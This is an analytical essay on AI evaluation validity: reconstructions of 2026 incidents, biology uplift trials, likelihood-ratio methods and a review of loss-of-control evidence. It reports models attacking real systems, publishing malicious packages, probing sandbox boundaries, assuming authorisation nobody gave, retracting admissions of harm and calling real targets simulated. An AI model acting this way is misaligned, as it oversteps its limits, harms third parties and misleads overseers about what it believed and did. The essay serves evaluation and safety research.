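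The two columns also rank the models differently, with a rank correlation of zero, so a model's rank in the hacking exercise would not have helped predict its rank in the ordinary tasks. (Anthropic's text names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but its figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.) Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two scenarios differ in more than their subject. Still, if one simulation of reckless behaviour cannot predict another, there is little reason to expect either to predict real behaviour accurately. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models.

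A third scenario recreated parts of the Hugging Face attack but made the hacking easy, so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat for higher scores did so in 38% of runs.

The zero results are welcome, but in the real attack agents influenced one another, which is hard to recreate. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent sent it the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anthropic now plans to test its models in settings with several agents.

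### When a model thinks it is in a test

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had described the setting as simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of the runs where it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

These models may have behaved worse than they would have elsewhere, because they thought they were in a test and nobody could get hurt. Evaluators usually worry that evaluation awareness will make a model behave better in a test. These models stated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, but in other cases the only signs of this awareness may be in the network's internal activity.

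One argument for dismissing the harmful runs is that the models correctly described the setting as fake. By that argument, the runs don't show a tendency to cause real harm, just as an actor who stabs someone with a rubber knife doesn't show a tendency to commit murder.

That argument would work if models could reliably tell a test from the real world, but the 2026 incidents show that they can't. Suppose a model takes a real setting for a simulation with probability *m*. It does serious harm at a rate $h_s$ when it thinks the setting is simulated and $h_r$ when it thinks the setting is real. Its rate of harm in real settings is then

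$$R = m\,h_s + (1-m)\,h_r$$

Suppose a hypothetical model never does serious harm when it believes a setting is real, but does so 40% of the time when it believes it is in a simulation. If it mistakes one real setting in ten for a simulation, it will do serious harm in 4% of real runs. Harmful behaviour is therefore relevant to real danger even when the model has recognised that it is in a simulation, and an evaluator who wants to discount that behaviour needs to know how often the model mistakes real settings for simulations.

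In Anthropic's tests, newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. But the formula also assumes that a model's behaviour follows from its belief about the setting. If a model is already set on a course of action and then describes the setting in whatever way lets it continue, making the setting more realistic will change the description more than the behaviour.

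### Why stated belief is weak evidence

In its July report, Anthropic mostly took the models' reasoning at face value and wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its main evidence was what Claude had written.

Anthropic had changed its mind after a series of experiments on the transcripts. In one, researchers had Mythos 5 continue many times from the point where it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. When they first added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

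So the evidence changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions. In one replay, the model wrote that the target was either real or a very complete simulation, then added "proceeding regardless".

Other experiments pointed the same way:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.
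- When researchers paused the run and asked whether it might be causing real harm, the model said so 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when they told it that nobody would read the answer.
- When the model did admit that harm was possible, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back.

The gap between 79% and 1% is partly due to the method. The copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model was working on another task and often didn't comment on the evidence. But in 72% of its actions, the original model called the evidence part of the simulation, so inattention can't fully explain the gap. It had also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be an unusual requirement for a training exercise.

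However, Mythos 5's view of the setting did affect its behaviour, but only once researchers had removed nearly all doubt that the target was real. When they added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, in every replay the model stopped trying to publish the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Part of the model's behavior also looks more like a habit of carrying on than a considered belief about simulations. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

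Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. At 19% of the points where the model called the setting simulated, the translation suggested the setting was real. The translations can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's words differed from its internal state.

Stated belief seems even less informative in the other incidents. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed that it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. In replays, evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it accessed the company's site from 69% to 23%, and in that 23% it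 mostly just read pages.

The internal research model initially seemed the most responsible of the group because it stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic first saw this as grounds for "cautious optimism". But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original decision was therefore at least partly luck, although the model might still have stopped later in the other replays.

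The four models attacked real systems whether they described them as real, as simulated or simply as part of the exercise. Asking a model what it believed is easy and sometimes useful, but the answer does not predict behaviour well enough to justify clearing or blaming the model. Replaying the run with different evidence is a better test, though it has its own problems. For example, the replay starts from a transcript in which the model may already have done something harmful, and the model may continue simply because of that.

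### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

Anthropic gives several reasons not to treat its 82%, 31% and 33% figures as estimates of real-world behaviour. The AI system that ran the scenario was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The messages from supposed humans were written by an AI and may have sounded like it, in which case a model that called them fake was reasoning well.

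The last problem is the hardest to solve. In the real incidents, a large part of what went wrong was that a model called its surroundings simulated when they were real. A simulated reconstruction can copy the network, the task and the false instructions, but it cannot reproduce that error, because a model that says the same thing there is correct.

Anthropic considers the worst behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The sandbox results give some reason to doubt this, although they also came from a simulation. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary more than half the time, even though its tasks were ordinary programming and data work.

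AISI separately recreated its own incident and was less willing to excuse the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

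That advice seems right for deciding whether a problem exists. If a model will convince itself that real people are fake, it should not be excused because it called simulated people fake. The advice is less helpful for estimating the problem's size, because some of those 31% and 33% of runs may come from models that correctly recognized a clumsy simulation and would have recognized a real setting just as easily.

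The same uncertainty applies to the better behavior of newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had extra training in respecting limits and giving up on impossible tasks, and the second version distorted evidence in its own favor much less often. But that comparison also took place in a simulation, so it cannot rule out test awareness as the explanation.

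To separate the two, evaluators would have to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is in a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has reported how often this awareness influences its models but very little about how it changes their behaviour. In 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the network's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Evaluators cannot correct the test results from these percentages alone, because the percentages do not show whether the model behaved better or worse when it recognised the test.

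## Biology tasks on a computer and in the laboratory

A hacking agent can do all its work on a computer, but making a pathogen involves handling liquids and living cells. Tests of whether AI could help someone do that are mostly written problems, which don't test laboratory work. Evaluators want to know how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone, a difference called uplift.

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. One gave them problems on a computer and found a large gain. The other had them work with harmless materials in a real laboratory and found no significant gain in how many finished the work. The people and tasks differed, so the studies are not a controlled comparison, but both used models from about mid-2025.

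### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one longer coding task each, with or without AI. Those with AI could consult several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

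The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. If accuracy is $p_0$ with the internet alone and $p_{\text{AI}}$ with AI, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{1-p_{\text{AI}}} = 4.16 \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

This odds ratio would raise accuracy from 5% to about 18%, or about three and a half times. (Zhang and colleagues report adjusted figures of about 5% and just over 17%.) The same odds ratio would raise accuracy from 50% to 81%, which is less than double.

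The gain is still large. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

AI did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem on which people averaged 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost most of its advantage because they had given everyone the published paper describing the method. If so, much of the gain on other tests may have come from finding the right information. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

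### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the laboratory offered each person 39 four-hour sessions.

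The five tasks together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus used does not cause disease, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that the products could not be combined into anything dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and read online forums, but could not ask anyone for help.

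The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) |
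|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing the virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The P-value for the main result was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, at least four of the nine completions would come from the AI group about 76% of the time.

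### What nine completions can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters and biology experts had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested. Few people finished even though the researchers had cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target. (They made this change before learning who was in which group.)

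The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate is about 2% to 13%. This rules out the forecast of 27% for similar people under these conditions. It also rules out the idea that AI in 2025 could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist within two months.

The trial does not rule out the possibility that AI doubles the completion rate. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

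Doubling the success rate among novices would matter for judging danger. If 1,000 novices tried and 66 succeeded without AI, doubling the rate would produce another 66 successes, although most would still fail.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

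The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. A statistical model that accounted for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

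Partial progress would be more useful to an attacker than it was in the trial, because the participants had to stop after eight weeks and a determined attacker could keep trying.

Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about four people would have managed both. Nine did, five of them without AI, so success was concentrated in a few unusually capable or persistent people. An attacker might well resemble those nine more than the average undergraduate, and a trial of this size provides very little evidence about how much AI helps such people.

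### A smaller trial with an easier task

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

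| | With AI (of 5) | Internet only (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

With groups this small, chance would produce a first-attempt difference at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have raised success in both groups.

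Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, and recommended choosing one that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the risk in that advice. If almost nobody can complete the task with AI either, researchers again have little to compare. Researchers also learned little from Habitat's early navigation tests, because nearly every policy succeeded.

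In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The team found this problem by watching people work, and a written test would miss it. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### The two studies on one scale

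A gain on separate questions isn't directly comparable with finishing a chain of laboratory tasks, but one way to compare them is to apply the odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang's study to the internet group's success rates at Active Site.

| Core task | Internet only | With AI, if the odds had risen 4.16 times | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 48% | 16% |
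| Producing the virus | 12% | 36% | 18% |

A shortfall this large across all three tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. For assembling DNA, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio extends only to about 1.9. An evaluator who assumed that the computer result would carry over to the laboratory would have badly overestimated the uplift.

The age of the models can't explain much of the difference, because both studies used models from roughly the same period. The laboratory group even received GPT-5 towards the end.

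### Missing skill or bad advice

The obvious explanation is that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see how to do the work.

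But the pattern across tasks does not fit this explanation well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful technique. It did not help with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces before the lab work starts.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from a joint project between the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method.

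That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may be too high, because people who planned well were probably also careful in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice from the models clearly contributed to the failures.

Part of the gap between the computer results and the trial's laboratory results came from a step that evaluators could have tested on a computer. Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, whereas a novice may leave out something the model needs to know. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2025 did much worse on poorly written requests. A test that used novices' own questions, with the same confusing list of materials, might have better predicted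 the trial's result.

Researchers still disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, and that only expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, takes years. They base this on their own laboratory experience and on how many students learn these skills.

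The trial supports part of their argument. Without a teacher, about 80% of participants learned to measure liquids accurately and 62% grew cells. Only 15% produced the virus, even though the trial left out some of the work of a real project. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, did not make participants obtain materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into one project. Lack of hands-on skill is therefore one of several obstacles that a written biology test leaves out.

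### How people used the models

Weak elicitation probably reduced the uplift in both studies. On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices in Zhang's study scored only 25% with AI. The novices' answers left out much of the information the models could have provided, even though they were working at a computer and had plenty of time.

At Active Site, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model could have analyzed a photograph of their cells. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but it is weak evidence because people who are struggling may ask for more help. Over the eight weeks, the AI group grew less confident that AI was helping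 them, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them.

Differences between the participants may also have contributed. Some of Zhang's novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, while the Active Site participants got four hours of general training.

The studies can't show how much each cause contributed. To separate them, researchers would need to give the same people the written questions and the laboratory tasks, then compare each person's results. They could also give some participants correct instructions. If those participants still failed, the main obstacle would be hands-on skill, and if they succeeded, it would be the quality of the advice.

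### Whether novices are the right people to test

One objection to both studies is that someone with a biology degree is more worrying than a novice. Such a person knows what to ask, notices a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise, and that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between neighbouring fields.

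Past attackers also had training. The Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan had members with scientific degrees working on biological weapons, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If AI helps trained people before it helps novices, policymakers who wait for a trial to show that it helps novices will act too late.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million in either group would try to cause a pandemic. The expected number of people who would try is then about 300 novices and 0.2 experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

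This reply depends on how likely a novice is to succeed at the whole project. If the chance were 5%, as in the trial, no expert could be 1,500 times as likely to succeed, so novices would pose more of the risk. But the trial covered only part of the work. If four further obstacles each stopped nine novices in ten, a novice's chance would fall to five in a million. Experts would then pose as much risk as novices if their chance were only 0.75%. The reply also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, but nobody knows whether that is true.

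We therefore can't tell from the numbers which group matters more, and the argument about timing is a reason to study both. The Active Site result is no reassurance about trained users, because the trial did not include them. Experts are harder to study because their skills vary so much. Researchers could have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices, and compare each person's results.

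### Newer models and slow trials

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as a "snapshot" of mid-2025. Models have since improved a great deal, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They think a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but they are predicting how people will perform in a laboratory from tests of models on a computer, and the original trial gives reason to be cautious about that kind of inference.

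A member of the Active Site trial team described its practical lessons in an article published by METR. While models still scored below experts on biology tests, a company could use those scores to help rule out danger. Models now outscore experts on most of them, so the scores can no longer help rule out danger, but they do not prove it either. Only a study of people doing laboratory work can reduce the uncertainty much further, and such studies are slow. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running.

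The article proposes a new trial about every six months, alongside quick computer tests of each new model. Cost is not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for one widely used biology benchmark, and adding another model once the participants are in place costs little. The plan works better for models that a company can restrict later than for ones that anyone can download. The article also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that their models need them.

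It also says that trials could underestimate real-world danger if people get better at using AI over time, or if someone builds a tool that makes a model easier to use. The laboratory study could equally overestimate the danger, because it left out many of the obstacles that an attacker would face.

Forecasters expect the risk of harm to rise less steeply than uplift in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The same forecasters overestimated the uplift in the 2025 trial, so their estimate is only a rough guide.

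Companies have made computer tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy images in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of real results. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. These tests should catch more of the planning errors that held back the Active Site participants, but they don't cover the handling of real samples.

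Automation could make that omission less important. In RAND's hacking tests, an agent that did the work itself easily solved puzzles that novices following a chatbot's advice had failed to solve. The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory where machines do the handling. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. If such laboratories become common, a model's score on a computer will be better evidence of what its user could achieve. AutoDNA is still limited, since people had to build it, prepare its chemicals and fix some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

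## How to weigh a simulated result when judging danger

How much a simulated result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how easily a harmless system could have produced it. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the system has the dangerous ability than if it lacks it:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{able})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unable})}$$

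A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A higher ratio makes the ability more likely, and a lower one makes it less likely. The evaluator multiplies the odds they had before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can breach a defended company network. All the numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability and 80 would not.

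An evaluator can test a model on a cyber range with or without defenders. Models with the ability pass either range 95% of the time. Models without it pass the defended range only 5% of the time, but they pass the undefended range half the time because nobody there reacts to their mistakes.

| Result | Able models (of 20) | Unable models (of 80) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is able |
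|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the undefended range | 19 | 40 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Passes the defended range | 19 | 4 | 19 | 83% |
| Fails the undefended range | 1 | 40 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Fails the undefended range after poor elicitation | 8 | 40 | 0.8 | 17% |

A pass on the defended range is ten times stronger evidence than a pass on the undefended one. In the last row, the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, so able models fail 40% of the time. These limits would probably lower the pass rate of unable models too. If they lowered it in the same proportion, the final figure would be 13% instead of 17%, which is still far less reassuring than 2%.

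People who start with different opinions can use the same ratio. Someone who starts at 5% would move to 50% after a pass on the defended range but only to 9% after a pass on the undefended one.

An evaluator can't multiply the odds by 1.9 again for every repeated run, because the lack of defenders helps the model every time. Doing so would raise the chance from 20% to over 99% after twelve passes. If half of the unable models can always beat the undefended network and the other half never can, twelve passes leave the chance at 32%, the same as one pass.

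The main weakness of this method is that nobody has measured these pass rates for a real cyber range. To do so, evaluators would need models whose ability against defended networks they already knew. Suppose they tested five models that lacked the ability, and one passed. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%, so if a new model passed, the chance that it has the ability could be anywhere from 25% to 98%. Writing the numbers down is still useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on and which check would help most.

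### Trying hard enough to elicit the ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, calls for testing with the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If testers suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming, they must overcome the underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

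A model's failure in a simulated test deserves little weight if its score is still rising with the token budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of hacking agents rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens they use, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount. If a model solves 40% of tasks with one million tokens and 50% with ten million, the trend suggests 60% with 100 million. An evaluator who tested it only at one million wouldn't know that the score was still rising. Testing at two or three budgets is a simple way to find out.

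### Listing the missing obstacles

An evaluator should list the obstacles a real attacker would face and mark which ones the test includes. For a network attack, the list might include getting in, finding a weakness, avoiding detection and keeping access after staff respond. For a pathogen, it would include obtaining materials, planning the work, doing the hands-on work and combining the steps. The evaluator should also list anything that makes the test harder than reality, such as a time limit no attacker would face.

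The worked example suggests ranking missing obstacles by how many of the unable models that passed would have failed with the obstacle present. Defenders would have stopped 36 of the 40 unable models that passed the undefended range, so leaving defenders out lowered the probability that a passing model is able from 83% to 32%. An obstacle that would have stopped only four of the 40 hardly matters, because adding it would have raised that probability only from 32% to 35%.

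Experts will often disagree about how many models an obstacle would stop. If the answer would change the decision, evaluators should add the obstacle to the test, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did with AI defenders.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can show whether a model passed by using the ability the test was meant to measure. Suppose that four out of five models that pass the defended range without having the ability do so by finding a leaked answer or exploiting a fault in the scoring. If a reader catches all of those cases, only 1% of models without the ability will pass without these shortcuts. A model that passes without them will then have a 96% chance of having the ability, compared with 83% if no one checks the transcripts.

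Failures need the same scrutiny. Kirgis and colleagues describe models that stop working on a task without explanation, which may be a form of refusal. They also found agents that ran out of time but would have finished if they had been slightly more efficient. Partial progress can matter too, since an agent may complete several difficult steps without improving its final score.

How thoroughly evaluators need to read an agent's logs depends on what they want to show. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish that an agent does something dangerous, such as deleting a database. These incidents are rare and easy to check by hand, so the search should flag anything suspicious, even if many flags turn out to be false alarms. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires a much more careful count.

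Evaluators can also run an agent they know is useless. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. At that rate, the likelihood ratio for a pass on a typical task can't be much above 2.6, even if capable systems always pass. This check takes almost no effort, and evaluators should do it before they publish a score.

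### Changing the test, and simulated customers

Changing one condition at a time shows what a score depends on. Kadian and colleagues found the sliding problem in Habitat this way, and evaluators can likewise vary a network's defenders, a model's tools or the wording of its instructions. Studies of AI customer-service agents show both the value and the limits of this check.

Many tests of AI agents that serve customers use another language model to play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

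The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They picked three tasks for each number of times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but there were large errors in both directions on particular groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of human customers. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

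Chance probably explains part of the first error. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of producing five failures in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably had a success rate above zero. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 21-point error on the middle tasks, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

The error also depended on who the real customers were. The average difference between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that is a reasonable guide for one group can therefore be a poor guide for another.

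Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real confusion and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The paper calls this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate.

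In the study, simulated customers reproduced success rates better than they reproduced behaviour. Across tasks of different difficulty, success rates with the best simulated customer differed from those with real people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of real people. On a combined index of behaviour, results and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 and real people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

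The customers' excessive politeness matters for judging danger because some attacks depend on deceiving people. In AISI's July incident, a human maintainer refused to approve Mythos 5's malicious code. If a language model as agreeable as these customers had played the maintainer, it might have approved the code, and the test would have overstated the danger. Trying other models in that role would not have revealed the problem if they were all too agreeable. Changing the conditions can expose a fragile result, but one that holds up may still depend on a flaw that every version shares.

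Only a comparison with reality can reveal a shared flaw, so evaluators should run at least a few paired trials where it is safe. They can then correct the simulated score with the method Badithela and colleagues used for robots. When the real task is too dangerous, the best substitute is a harmless task with the same obstacles.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real use and experts' attempts to make a system fail. This helps most when the methods have different weaknesses. A mock network without defenders and an expert's attack on real, hardened software can both mislead, but probably for different reasons.

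Caban proposes a formula for how errors accumulate:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

The three terms are the shares of valid information that survive the choice of tasks, the simulation and the scoring. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% is left. The formula is a useful warning against treating each flaw as minor, but it can't be used to correct a score. Caban presents it as a rule of thumb and could not measure the third term for any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

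### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Evidence is especially weak on whether AI systems could escape human control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-replicate. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

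None of the studies had high external validity. Many used artificial crises or told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, so the model may have been following a script. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations. They warn against reading "weakly plausible" as a low probability.

Most of these results have a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, so each should raise concern slightly. The increase is small because a model that would never deceive anyone in ordinary use might still do so when an experimenter has set up a scene that calls for it. But a result doesn't count as evidence against the risk just because the experiment was artificial.

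The rating system makes strong conclusions hard to reach. A study needed top marks on at least two of the three questions to count as strong evidence. None got top marks for external validity, so a study needed them on both of the other questions. Only one did, and it found that models lacked situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about themselves and their circumstances. Overall, the review judged this ability "weakly implausible".

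That judgement covers models released up to mid-2025. It is a poor guide to models from late 2026, which often recognise when they are being tested. The review warns that its evidence lags behind the newest systems.

Uuk and colleagues also argue that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities responsibly with high external validity. For example, nobody should let an AI system try to escape onto the open internet to see whether it can. They therefore want regulators to expect less direct evidence for these risks than for simpler ones. That is reasonable, but it removes a safeguard against false alarms, so regulators need another way to tell serious concerns from far-fetched ones. They could require separate evidence for each step of an escape, such as whether a model can copy its own files, obtain a server and avoid notice.

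### Whether lessons from robotics apply

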